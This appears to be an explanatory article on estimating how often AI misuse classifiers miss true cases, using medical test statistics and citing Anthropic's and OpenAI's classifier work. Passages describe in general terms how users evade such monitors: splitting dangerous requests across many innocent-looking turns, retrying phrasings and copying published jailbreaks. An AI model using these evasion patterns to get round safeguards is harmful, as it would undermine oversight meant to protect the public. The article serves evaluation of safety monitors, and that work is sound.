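# Estimating how often AI misuse classifiers miss true cases when the validation data are unrepresentative

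## Misuse classifiers, and what a miss rate measures

A misuse classifier is an automated system that flags conversations in which someone seeks or receives prohibited help from an AI model, such as help with a chemical weapon or a cyberattack. Companies that run large AI models use these classifiers in addition to training the model to refuse, though determined users can sometimes get around either safeguard. A classifier's miss rate is the share of true misuse it fails to flag, and anyone who wants to know how much protection the classifier gives has to estimate this rate.

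The miss rate is hard to estimate because a missed conversation looks like a harmless one in the operator's records. Operators therefore measure the rate on test cases whose true status they already know, but these cases usually differ from the misuse that real users attempt. Doctors faced the same problem earlier with laboratory tests and scans, and much of their vocabulary applies here. The American biostatistician Jacob Yerushalmy introduced two of the main terms, sensitivity and specificity, in 1947.

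### From score to flag

A misuse classifier gives each conversation a score, which is higher when the conversation looks more likely to involve misuse. The operator picks a threshold, and the system flags conversations that score above it. It then blocks the answer or sends the conversation to a person for review. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also causes more false alarms, so a miss rate applies only to a particular threshold.

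*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. The system guards against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. While the model writes its answer, a classifier called a linear probe uses very little compute to calculate a running score from the model's internal activations. If that score passes a threshold, a second classifier, a fine-tuned language model that needs more compute, also scores the exchange. The system combines the two scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45 and refuses if the result is too high. A true case whose probe score never passes the threshold doesn't reach the second classifier, so the system misses it however good that classifier is. In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system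 as a whole flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal.

That 0.05% is a flag rate, which counts correct and mistaken flags together. It shows that at most 0.05% of queries were flagged by mistake, but it gives no information about misses. Five hundred flags in a million queries could include every case of misuse in the traffic or none of them.

### The two-by-two table

To tell correct flags from mistaken ones, an evaluator needs a further fact about each conversation, namely its true status. Suppose that an operator handles 1,000,000 conversations, of which 100 are misuse. Suppose also that the classifier flags 90% of the misuse and leaves 99.9% of the benign conversations alone. With the false alarms rounded from 999.9 to 1,000, the counts are these:

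| | Misuse | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 1,000 | 1,090 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 998,900 | 998,910 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

All the usual measures are ratios of numbers in this table, and they differ mainly in what stands below the line.

| Measure | Definition | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | share of all conversations that are misuse | 100 / 1,000,000 | 0.01% |
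| Sensitivity (recall) | share of misuse that the classifier flags | 90 / 100 | 90% |
| Miss rate (false negative rate) | share of misuse left unflagged | 10 / 100 | 10% |
| Specificity | share of benign conversations left unflagged | 998,900 / 999,900 | 99.9% |
| Precision (positive predictive value) | share of flagged conversations that are misuse | 90 / 1,090 | about 8% |
| False omission rate | share of unflagged conversations that are misuse | 10 / 998,910 | about 1 in 100,000 |

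Sensitivity and specificity are calculated down the columns, among cases with the same true status. *Diagnostic tests 1* (Altman and Bland, 1994) reports that a liver scan was abnormal in 231 of 258 patients with a diseased liver, so its sensitivity was 0.90 and it missed 27 patients. Precision and the false omission rate are calculated along the rows, among cases with the same classifier result, and they depend on prevalence. *Diagnostic tests 2* (Altman and Bland, 1994) compares the scan's precision in a hospital sample where 75% of patients had the disease with its precision in a setting where 25% do. Assuming sensitivity and specificity stay the same, precision drops from 0.88 to 0.45.

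Their formula for precision, and the matching one for the false omission rate, are:

precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

false omission rate = (miss rate × prevalence) / [miss rate × prevalence + specificity × (1 − prevalence)]

When misuse is rare and specificity is high, the denominator of the second formula is close to 1, so the false omission rate is roughly the miss rate times the prevalence. With a miss rate of 10% and a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, this comes to 1 in 100,000. Because misuse is rare, the figure would be tiny even if the classifier were bad.

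People easily confuse these ratios. *Simple tools for understanding risks*, an article for doctors, reports that many doctors have trouble telling sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value apart, and recommends using whole-number counts like those in the table above. The size of the resulting error depends on prevalence. In *How to read a paper*, a guide to medical studies, an imaginary jury convicts two of every three murderers, and one in four of the people it acquits is guilty. The jury's miss rate is 33% and its false omission rate is 25%, so confusing the two would cause a fairly small error. In the million conversations, the miss rate is 10% and the false omission rate is 0.001%, a ten-thousandfold difference.

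A classifier that flags none of the 1,000,000 conversations misses all 100 cases of misuse, so its miss rate is 100%. Yet its false omission rate is only 0.01%, and its accuracy, the share of all conversations that it labels correctly, is 99.99%. The working classifier has a lower accuracy, 99.90%, because of its 1,000 false alarms. Eisenberg, a physician who wrote about the same effect in published test results, notes that accuracy always lies between sensitivity and specificity and moves with prevalence. At a prevalence of 0.01%, accuracy almost equals specificity, and how the classifier labels the 100 true cases barely affects it.

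Precision does not measure the miss rate either. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), a post on detecting users in mental distress, compares the task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. A classifier can therefore have a precision of 8% and a sensitivity of 90%. If there were 100 true cases, a classifier that flagged one of them and nothing else would have a precision of 100% but miss the other 99.

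### What is counted, and among whom

The figure of ten misses in a hundred refers to conversations. An operator could equally count messages, accounts or completed harms, and the miss rate changes with the unit chosen. Prevalence also depends on the unit. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but only 0.01% of messages did.

Miss rates also depend on whether we count conversations or accounts. Suppose the 100 misuse conversations come from 40 accounts, and an account counts as caught once the classifier has flagged any of its misuse. If all ten missed conversations belong to one persistent user whom the classifier never flagged, the miss rate by account is 1 in 40, or 2.5%. If they belong to ten users who each attempted misuse once, it is 10 in 40, or 25%, even though the same classifier flagged the same conversations in both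 cases.

Counting by message causes a different problem, because the harm may not be in any single message. In a later post about risk that becomes clear only over time, OpenAI describes the signals as subtle, spread across messages or buried in ordinary conversation. That work concerns self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI names biology and cyber safety only as areas it may explore. But someone who splits a dangerous request into innocent-looking steps also spreads the signals across messages. An evaluator who labels each message separately might then mark none of them as a true case, and so count no misses.

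The miss rate can be much higher if the unit is the completed harm. Someone who tries ten phrasings of a request and gets one through may have everything they wanted, even though the classifier flagged the other nine. The timing of a flag also matters. Cunningham and colleagues graded the harmfulness of the model's whole answer, but counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point while the model was writing. A flag raised after the dangerous part of the answer therefore still counted as a catch, and they acknowledge that their method may understate how often attacks succeed.

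Published figures do not always use the same unit. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025), which describes the predecessor of the Anthropic system discussed above, reported that its classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly sampled conversations. The later paper presents its own rate, 0.05% of queries, as an improvement on that figure. A conversation with many queries has many chances to trigger a refusal, so some of the gap may come from counting conversations rather than queries. The later paper also reports a rate of 0.073% for the last-generation system it used as a baseline, which suggests that most of the gap from 0.38% comes from differences in counting, traffic or set-up rather than from the newest design.

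An evaluator must also decide what counts as a true case. If a user asks for a nerve agent recipe and the model refuses on its own, an unflagged conversation is a miss if the classifier is meant to find people who seek such help, but not if it is meant to stop harmful answers. The two definitions give the miss rate different denominators, and studies of attack success generally use something closer to the second.

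A miss rate also depends on the target population, the real conversations to which the claimed rate is meant to apply. A rate for chemical weapons requests on a consumer app may not hold for cyberattack requests from programmers who reach the same model through their own software, if only because the case mix (the proportions of easy and hard cases among the true ones) will differ. The claim "the classifier misses 10% of misuse" is therefore incomplete. A complete claim, which someone could in principle check, would be that the classifier at its present threshold fails to flag 10% of the conversations in which users of the consumer app sought help with chemical weapons during the first half of the year.

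### Random error

Even a perfect sample from the target population gives only an estimate. If an evaluator tests n misuse cases and the classifier misses x of them, the estimated miss rate is p = x/n, and chance alone will move p up or down from one sample to the next. A 95% confidence interval expresses this. It comes from a procedure that, over many repeated samples, would produce a range containing the true rate about 95% of the time. The textbook version, the Wald interval, is

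p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, showed that this formula behaves erratically, often containing the true value less often than it should, and that the usual textbook advice on when it is safe is misleading. For small samples they recommend the Wilson interval or the similar Jeffreys interval. With z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is

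[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

For an observed miss rate of 10% it gives:

| Misuse cases tested | Missed | 95% interval for the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 5.5% to 17.4% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 8.3% to 12.0% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 9.4% to 10.6% |

The n in these formulas is the number of misuse cases. Benign conversations don't count, so a random sample of a million conversations with 100 misuse cases has an n of only 100, which is the top row. The formulas also treat the cases as independent draws, but a thousand variations on one trick by the same tester provide much less information than a thousand unrelated attempts.

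When the classifier misses nothing, the Wald interval runs from zero to zero, which is absurd. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives a simple formula, due to the statistician Hanley, for surgeons reporting series of operations without a death or a complication. If an event has not occurred in n trials, and n is above 30, the upper 95% limit for its probability is about 3/n. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no miss in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996, and because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p is about 3/n. No misses in 100 cases is therefore compatible with a miss rate of up to 3%, and an evaluator who wants to claim a rate below 1% needs about 300 true cases with no misses.

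This rule of three works for any of the proportions in the table. When the event is rare, the upper limit can imply much worse performance than the observed zero does. *The First Positive*, an article on medical testing, considers a disease that affects one person in 250,000 and a test with no false positives in 13,000 trials. If the false positive rate were actually zero, the test's precision would be 100%. At a rate of one in 13,000, precision would be 4.9%, and at the upper limit of three in 13,000 it would be 1.7%.

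By the same arithmetic, a classifier can miss most misuse even when reviewers find none in a large sample of unflagged conversations. Suppose reviewers read 3,000 unflagged conversations, chosen at random from the million, and find no misuse. The false omission rate is then below 0.1%, with 95% confidence. But 0.1% of the 998,910 unflagged conversations is about 1,000, so the classifier could have missed as many as 1,000 cases while catching 90, a miss rate of about 92%. Reviewers would probably also find no misuse in a sample of this size if they checked the classifier that flags nothing.

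The 3/n limit is an upper bound and a poor best guess of the rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) warns that cautious upper limits can backfire when used in further calculations. It argues for stating prior beliefs about the rate and working with the whole range of plausible values.

### Bias

Random error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, so four times as many cases halve the width of the confidence interval. Bias is a systematic gap between the rate the test measures and the rate in the target population, and a larger sample of the same kind does not reduce it. Suppose a classifier misses 10% of real misuse but only 2% of the cases in a test set, because the test cases are easier. With 10,000 test cases, the Wilson interval runs from 1.7% to 2.3%. With 100,000, it would be narrower but still close to 2%, far below the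 true rate of 10%.

In practice, unrepresentative data are often a bigger worry than a small sample. Cunningham and colleagues tested their classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers, people hired to attack the system, tried to extract weapons information. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the best single probe. If we treat that as a simple proportion of 7,000, the uncertainty interval is roughly 1.2% to 1.7%. This interval applies only to attacks by similar red-teamers, and it would be no wider if real offenders wrote in a style that the probe missed half the time. Unrepresentative data can also make the error rate look higher than it is in ordinary use. OpenAI chose the conversations for its mental health evaluations because they were likely to draw bad responses, and it states that the resulting error rates are not representative of average traffic.

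An operator could avoid the problem by sampling real traffic, but would need a great many people to review it. By the rule of three, claiming a miss rate below 1% requires 300 true cases with none missed. If 1 in 10,000 conversations is a true case, finding 300 means determining the true status of about 3,000,000 conversations.

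## Spectrum bias: why sensitivity depends on the mix of cases

A random sample of traffic contains very few true cases, so evaluators usually gather misuse examples in some other way and test the classifier on those. This seems to be justified by a standard lesson of medical statistics, that a test's sensitivity stays the same whether the disease is common or rare. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, a teaching article from 2021, recommends treating sensitivity and specificity as "inherently stable measures of test performance for all intents and purposes". If that is right, a test set in which half the conversations are misuse should give the same miss rate as traffic in which one in 10,000 is.

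The lesson follows from the fact that only true cases count towards sensitivity. If an operator deleted 900,000 benign conversations from the earlier table, prevalence would rise tenfold, but the classifier would still have flagged 90 of the 100 true cases. If prevalence rose instead because there were 200 true cases, the classifier would flag about 180, provided that the second hundred were like the first. So the lesson assumes that the mix of true cases stays the same when prevalence changes. The article adds in a parenthesis that population factors may make sensitivity vary with prevalence, but leaves this aside as an advanced topic.

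### Sensitivity as a weighted average

Suppose that N true cases fall into K kinds, with n₁ cases of the first kind, n₂ of the second and so on, and that the classifier flags a share s₁ of the first kind, s₂ of the second and so on. In total it flags n₁s₁ + n₂s₂ + … + n_K s_K cases. Dividing by N, and writing w₁ = n₁/N for the first kind's share of all cases, gives

overall sensitivity = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K.

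The shares add up to 1, so the miss rate is a weighted average too:

miss rate = w₁(1 − s₁) + w₂(1 − s₂) + … + w_K(1 − s_K).

The weights are the case mix. Suppose the classifier's sensitivity is 0.98 for overt misuse, which asks outright for prohibited help; 0.80 for indirect misuse, which hides the purpose behind a story or pretext; and 0.40 for many-turn misuse, which spreads the request over a long series of innocent-looking steps. The table shows the results for two different mixes of 1,000 true cases each.

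| Kind of misuse | Sensitivity | Cases, 80/15/5 mix | Missed | Cases, 30/30/40 mix | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overt | 0.98 | 800 | 16 | 300 | 6 |
| Indirect | 0.80 | 150 | 30 | 300 | 60 |
| Many-turn | 0.40 | 50 | 30 | 400 | 240 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 76 | 1,000 | 306 |

With the same classifier at the same threshold, the miss rate is 7.6% in the 80/15/5 mix and 30.6% in the 30/30/40 mix. Prevalence doesn't appear in the formula, so the textbook claim is correct about prevalence. But an evaluator who measured 7.6% on a test set with the first mix would understate the miss rate fourfold if real misuse had the second.

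The gap between the two miss rates is the sum, over the three kinds of case, of the change in each kind's share times its miss rate: −0.50 × 0.02 + 0.15 × 0.20 + 0.35 × 0.60 = 0.23. Most of the gap, 0.21, comes from the many-turn cases. If the classifier caught every kind equally well, changing the mix would not change the miss rate. As long as the three sensitivities stay the same, the miss rate for any mix lies between 2% and 60%, the rates for the easiest and hardest kinds.

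In practice, whatever changes the amount of misuse often changes the mix too. Suppose an operator receives 100 true cases in the 80/15/5 mix, and then a wave of account bans prevents 70 of the 80 overt ones. Of the 30 cases that remain, 10 are overt, 15 indirect and 5 many-turn, and the classifier misses an average of 6.2 of them. Prevalence falls by more than two thirds, and the miss rate rises from 7.6% to about 21%, even though the number of missed cases falls slightly, from 7.6 to 6.2.

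The same thing happens when cases differ in degree rather than kind. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, a 2016 article, models a population with a measurement X and a fixed threshold, and lowers the prevalence of disease by lowering the average of X. Sensitivity then falls and specificity rises, and both vary by 30%. A likely reason is that when the whole population is healthier, the people who are still ill tend to have mild cases, which lie close to the threshold. The article concludes that a test developed among hospital patients will typically have lower sensitivity when general practitioners use it for screening.

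A test set with few hard cases also gives a poor estimate of how often the classifier misses them. In a set of 300 true cases with the 80/15/5 mix, only 15 are many-turn. If the classifier misses 9 of the 15, the Wilson interval for its miss rate on many-turn cases runs from 36% to 80%. This uncertainty hardly affects the overall miss rate for the test set, where many-turn cases have a weight of 0.05. In traffic where their weight is 0.40, the same uncertainty alone would put the overall miss rate anywhere between about 21% and 39%.

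### "Effect" or "bias"

*A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* (Elie and Coste, 2008) traces the idea of "spectrum bias" to the physicians David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein, who described it in 1978. They observed that a test's sensitivity and specificity could differ between groups of patients, depending on the severity of the disease, its location in the body and the patients' other clinical features. "Spectrum" refers to this range of patients.

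Many researchers have since reported such differences for other tests, but they disagree about the name. Mulherin and Miller put the question in the title of a 2002 article, *Spectrum bias or spectrum effect?* The case for "effect", as Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021) put it in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, is that an estimate from a narrow group of patients is valid for that group. A sensitivity of 0.40 for many-turn misuse, for example, may be accurate for that kind of misuse. The case for "bias" is that people apply the estimate to a group it doesn't describe and get a wrong answer.

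Elie and Coste, following earlier work by Goehring and colleagues, use both words and separate them by means of likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is the factor by which a test result should change the odds that the patient has the disease:

positive likelihood ratio = sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

negative likelihood ratio = miss rate / specificity

By their definition, any difference in sensitivity or specificity between groups is a spectrum effect. The effect is a spectrum bias if it also changes the likelihood ratios, because a doctor who used the wrong group's ratio would misjudge a patient's chance of being ill.

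They tried this out on 1,781 women who had taken part in a French study of the cervical smear test. Of these, 1,320 had come for routine screening, and 461 were at a referral clinic because an earlier smear had looked abnormal. Every woman had a smear and also a colposcopy, an examination of the cervix, with a biopsy if the doctor saw anything abnormal. The colposcopy and biopsy served as the reference standard, the procedure whose verdict counts as the truth. The women also had a test for human papillomavirus (HPV), the cause of cervical cancer. With ordinary clinical reading of the smears, the results were:

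| Group | Women | With disease | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive likelihood ratio | Negative likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine screening | 1,320 | 5% | 70% | 94% | 12.3 | 0.32 |
| Referral clinic | 461 | 62% | 93% | 60% | 2.3 | 0.12 |
| HPV negative | 1,244 | 6% | 64% | 93% | 9.3 | 0.38 |
| HPV positive | 537 | 53% | 95% | 76% | 4.0 | 0.07 |

The smear missed 30% of the diseased women at routine screening and 7% of those at the referral clinic. The clinic supplied 285 of the 355 diseased women and the screening group 70, so the case-mix formula gives a pooled sensitivity of (285 × 0.93 + 70 × 0.70)/355, or about 88%. This is close to the clinic's 93% because most of the diseased women came from there, although three quarters of all the women were at routine screening.

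Differences between the two groups of women explain only part of this gap. In routine reading, the person who examined the slide knew the patient's history, and someone who expects disease may call more slides abnormal, which raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. Pathologists therefore read the slides again without that information. Sensitivity was then 75% in the screening group and 89% at the clinic, so the gap shrank from 23 points to 14. The same kind of expectation can bias a human reviewer who knows an account's history, but not a misuse classifier that scores only the conversation.

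Elie and Coste also found that smoking, European origin and level of education each seemed to affect the smear's accuracy when examined alone, but not once their regression model included HPV status, age and study setting. An evaluator who finds that a classifier misses more misuse in one language should similarly check whether people writing in that language make more indirect requests. Otherwise the evaluator may group the cases by a feature that has little effect on how hard they are to detect.

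In the clinical reading, age affected sensitivity and specificity but had no detectable influence on the likelihood ratios, so Elie and Coste count it as a spectrum effect without a spectrum bias. But for any informative test, sensitivity and specificity can't change while both likelihood ratios stay exactly the same, because the two ratios together determine them (specificity, for instance, equals the positive ratio minus 1, divided by the difference between the ratios). Their framework therefore separates differences that show up in the ratios from differences too small for the study to detect there. This distinction matters little for misuse classifiers, because when specificity is 99.9%, the negative likelihood ratio is almost equal to the miss rate, and anything that changes one changes the other.

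"Spectrum effect" is the simplest name for a real difference in accuracy between groups, and "spectrum bias" for the mistake of assuming that accuracy measured on one mix of groups holds for another. The difference between the smear's 70% and 93% sensitivity is a spectrum effect. A health service that planned its screening programme around the 93% would commit spectrum bias, because it would expect to miss 7 of every 100 cases but would miss 30.

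### One gate or two

The mix of cases in a study depends on how the investigators recruit participants. In a one-gate study, they recruit one group of people without knowing who has the disease, and give everyone both the test and the reference standard. In a two-gate study, also called a diagnostic case-control study, they recruit people known to have the disease from one source and people thought to be free of it from another.

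Two-gate studies are usually criticized for recruiting extreme cases and controls. Pavlou and colleagues write that the patients tend to be "the sickest of the sick", which inflates sensitivity, and the controls the "healthiest of the healthy", which inflates specificity. The investigators also choose the number of cases and controls, so the study can't measure precision directly. Pavlou and colleagues note that developers of deep-learning systems for reading scans still typically start with two-gate studies because they are convenient and make it easier to establish who has the disease.

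At a fixed threshold, the measured miss rate depends only on how the investigators found their cases. Exceptionally healthy controls raise the specificity but leave the sensitivity unchanged. A two-gate study could therefore measure the miss rate correctly even with unrealistic controls, as long as its cases matched the target population.

Even a single-gate study can have an unrepresentative mix of cases, since investigators can still choose which eligible patients to include. Pavlou and colleagues compare studies of ultrasound for blood clots in the leg. One study enrolled every eligible patient consecutively and found a sensitivity of 70%. Others, which did not enrol patients consecutively, reported 100%. Pavlou and colleagues suggest that the investigators in those studies may have left out complex cases, patients who were difficult to scan or ambiguous results.

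### How much the design matters

To compare the effect of study design across many different tests, researchers use the diagnostic odds ratio. This is the odds of a positive result among people with the disease, divided by the odds of a positive result among people without it:

diagnostic odds ratio = [sensitivity / miss rate] × [specificity / (1 − specificity)].

A relative diagnostic odds ratio compares studies that have some flaw with studies of the same test that lack it. A value of 1 means the flaw made no difference, and a value above 1 means the test looked better in the flawed studies.

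In *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999) collected 184 studies of 218 tests. They found that studies comparing a diseased group with separately recruited controls gave diagnostic odds ratios 3.0 times as high as studies of an ordinary clinical population (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5).

Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006) repeated the analysis with 487 studies from 31 meta-analyses, none of which Lijmer and colleagues had used. The factor was 4.9 for two-gate studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls, and 1.1 for the other two-gate studies. This weakly suggests that separate recruitment may exaggerate accuracy little by itself, and that most of the exaggeration comes from recruiting extremes. Only five studies compared severe cases with healthy controls, and the interval for their factor runs from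 0.6 to 37.3. The five came from two meta-analyses, which had different results. The design greatly exaggerated the accuracy of a laboratory test for bacterial infection, but had a much smaller effect for a questionnaire on alcohol abuse. The interval for the other two-gate studies, 0.4 to 3.4, includes the threefold effect that Lijmer and colleagues had found.

These factors are easier to judge as miss rates. Suppose a two-gate study measures a miss rate of 10%, or odds of 9 to 1 of catching a case. If the design inflated the diagnostic odds ratio threefold, and all of the inflation was in sensitivity, the true odds are 9/3, or 3 to 1, and the true miss rate is 25%. If the inflation affected sensitivity and specificity equally, the true odds are 9/√3, or about 5.2 to 1, and the true miss rate is about 16%.

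| Two-gate design | Relative diagnostic odds ratio (95% interval) | True miss rate behind a measured 10%, if only sensitivity is inflated | The same, if both are inflated equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, Lijmer and colleagues | 3.0 (2.0 to 4.5) | 25% (18% to 33%) | 16% |
| Severe cases and healthy controls, Rutjes and colleagues | 4.9 (0.6 to 37.3) | 35% (6% to 81%) | 20% |
| Other two-gate studies, Rutjes and colleagues | 1.1 (0.4 to 3.4) | 11% (4% to 27%) | 10% |

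These are averages over medical tests, so they aren't suitable for correcting the miss rate of a misuse classifier. But they show that an error as large as the one in the three-kind example is not unusual. The effect can be larger for particular tests. Pavlou and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of MRI scans for ruptured breast implants, in which accuracy was 14 times as high in studies of women with symptoms as in studies of women without them. The accuracy measure here must be based on odds, because other measures can't differ by such a factor.

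Selection can also make a test look worse than it is. Rutjes and colleagues found a factor of 0.5 (interval 0.3 to 0.9) when investigators chose patients because a doctor had referred them for the test, rather than because of their symptoms. They suspect that doctors treat the obvious cases without ordering the test and never order it for people who are very unlikely to be ill, so the patients who remain are the ones who are hard to diagnose.

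### Prevalence as a warning sign

If the mix of cases tends to change with prevalence, measured sensitivity should change with prevalence too, despite the textbook rule that it doesn't. Leeflang, Rutjes and colleagues (2013), in *Variation of a test’s sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, looked for this in 23 meta-analyses covering 416 studies. Sensitivity or specificity varied significantly with prevalence in 8 of the 23 (35%). Specificity tended to be lower where the disease was more common, but they found no systematic effect on sensitivity. Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023), using another large collection of diagnostic studies, also found lower specificity at higher prevalence, but they found higher sensitivity as well. The French smear data fit this pattern, with a prevalence of 5% at routine screening and 62% at the referral clinic.

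Neither team claims that prevalence itself changes a test's sensitivity. Leeflang and colleagues think that the range of patients probably affects both prevalence and accuracy, and they advise doctors to rely on studies whose prevalence is close to that of their own patients. This is reasonable advice in medicine, because places where more of the people tested have the disease, such as specialist clinics, often see sicker patients too.

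For AI misuse, prevalence does not reliably predict the miss rate. Prevalence might be high on a consumer app because many curious people make clumsy, overt requests, which are easy to catch, so the miss rate would be low. It might also be high because thousands of people are copying a published jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the safeguards, and then the miss rate could be very high. A difference in prevalence between the test set and real traffic is therefore a reason to suspect a different case mix, but an evaluator can't infer from it whether the miss rate measured on the test set is too high or too low.

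### Drivers who were already under arrest

Police drug recognition is a close parallel because the people being detected may also try to hide what they are doing. In the United States, trained officers examine drivers and give an opinion on whether a drug has impaired them and, if so, what type. Prosecutors use these opinions in court. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* (Kane, 2013) examines the three studies usually cited as evidence that the officers are accurate.

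One was a laboratory study by Bigelow and colleagues, who gave volunteers known doses of drugs. For every drug tested at more than one dose, the officers were worse at recognising people who had taken the lower dose. The experiment demonstrated this spectrum effect by deliberately varying the severity of the condition. But the accuracy figures that the study highlighted came from doses three and six times the usual prescription, so they are weak evidence of how well officers would recognise drivers who have taken a normal dose.

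The other two field studies were Compton's and Adler's. Ordinary officers had already arrested all of Compton's drivers for driving while impaired, and he included only those whose impairment was also apparent on a "cursory exam". Of these drivers, 72% had more than one drug in their bodies. Adler's drivers were also under arrest, and most had taken several drugs. Kane uses the term "forensic spectrum bias" for this testing of experts on people whose condition was obvious enough for non-experts to notice. A driver who hid the effects of a drug well enough to avoid arrest could not appear in either study as a miss.

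Kane used a standard 14-question checklist of study quality, which identifies flaws but doesn't measure their effect, so the size of the bias remains unknown. He found several other problems in all three studies, and the accuracy figures they featured were mostly closer to precision than to sensitivity. In Compton's study, for example, the blood test found some drug in 94% of the cases where an officer had said one was present. That figure would not give the miss rate even if the drivers had been representative. Still, Bigelow's dose comparison is direct evidence that mild cases are harder to recognise, and arrests select against mild cases. Testing a classifier only on misuse that somebody has already noticed could make its sensitivity look higher than it is for the same reason.

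### When cases are too rare for one gate

The single-gate design that critics of two-gate studies often recommend may not be feasible. Ukoumunne, Hyde and colleagues (2017), in *A directly comparative two-gate case–control diagnostic accuracy study*, wanted to compare two hearing tests for British children starting school. Only about 0.5% of these children have a hearing impairment, so with a single gate the team would have had to give 16,000 children a full hearing examination to find the 80 cases they wanted.

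The team instead recruited 75 children with known hearing loss from audiology services and 240 children from schools. They obtained complete results for 600 ears, of which the full examination classed 155 as impaired. The pure tone screen, the test already in use, caught 94.2% of these, and a newer handheld device, HearCheck, caught 89.0%. Specificity was 86.5% for HearCheck and 82.2% for the pure tone screen.

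The study itself showed a spectrum effect. The 19 impaired ears that passed at least one test had an average hearing level of 28 decibels, against 48 decibels for those that failed both (a higher number means worse hearing). If children with undiscovered hearing loss have milder impairments than children whom audiologists already treat, both tests will miss a larger share of impairments in schools than they did in the study. Ukoumunne and colleagues accept that the design may have exaggerated the accuracy of each test. They also note that they tested the children in quieter rooms than most schools have.

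Hyde, Ukoumunne and two colleagues defended the two-gate design in a conference abstract published in the collection by Gopalakrishna, Langendam and colleagues (2017), *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*. They expected the comparison between the two tests to be less biased, since the same easy cases would make both look better. They wrote that the rarity of cases had "compelled" them to use the design, and that investigators should keep it as an option and relearn how to carry it out with as little bias as possible. They also reported that accuracy differed markedly between cases found by different methods, and still urged caution about the exact size of the difference between the two tests.

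The argument about comparisons holds only if both tests tend to miss the same kinds of case. Suppose a second misuse classifier has sensitivities of 0.90 for overt misuse, 0.80 for indirect misuse and 0.70 for many-turn misuse. In the 80/15/5 mix it misses 12.5% of cases and the first classifier misses 7.6%, so the second looks clearly worse. In the 30/30/40 mix the second misses 21.0% and the first misses 30.6%. An operator who chose between them using a test set of mostly overt requests could pick the wrong one. Such a reversal is less likely for the hearing tests. The pure tone screen missed 9 of the 155 impaired ears, and HearCheck missed 7 of those 9 along with 10 others. HearCheck therefore caught only 2 ears that the pure tone screen missed, and a change in the mix would reverse their order only if ears like those 2 outnumbered ears like the other 10.

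Removing two-gate studies made little difference in a recent meta-analysis. In *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined nine studies of an automated test for the DNA of tuberculosis bacteria. The pooled sensitivity was 0.77 (95% interval 0.66 to 0.86), and the pooled specificity was 1.00. The researchers then left out four two-gate studies, which had recruited control patients without suspected tuberculosis. If those studies had exaggerated the test's accuracy, the estimates should have dropped. Sensitivity instead rose slightly to 0.80, while specificity fell to 0.99, and the researchers concluded that the design had not materially altered the result.

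This is less reassuring than it sounds. With only five studies left, the interval for sensitivity runs from 0.59 to 0.92, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from 8% to 41%. The other four studies were also dropped because of their controls, and unrealistic controls affect specificity, which was already almost perfect. Sensitivity depends on the patients with tuberculosis, and dropping those four studies doesn't make the patients in the remaining five any more representative.

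## Where the misuse examples in a test set come from

Because misuse is so rare, evaluators of misuse classifiers nearly always use a two-gate design, and the source of the true cases then determines the case mix. An evaluator can have a language model write them, ask experts to write them, save what red-teamers typed, reuse cases that an earlier classifier missed, take confirmed misuse from real traffic, or plant cases in live traffic without telling the people who run the safeguards. Each source favours some kinds of misuse over others:

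| Source | Over-represents | Under-represents | Measured miss rate, compared with real misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic prompts | Clear requests that fit the written policy | Disguised, many-turn and unforeseen misuse | Usually too low |
| Expert-written prompts | Technically precise requests | Novices' vague or clumsy requests | Unknown direction |
| Red-team attempts | Skilled, persistent attacks | Plain requests, and attacks that take months | Usually too high before developers fix the weaknesses, too low afterwards |
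| An earlier classifier's misses | Hard cases that somebody noticed | Easy cases, and misses that nobody noticed | Too high, unless developers have trained on them |
| Confirmed cases from traffic | Misuse that a classifier flagged or somebody reported | Misuse that nobody noticed | Usually too low |
| Planted cases | Whatever the planters thought of | Whatever they did not think of | Unknown direction, though the conditions are realistic |

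### Synthetic and expert-written prompts

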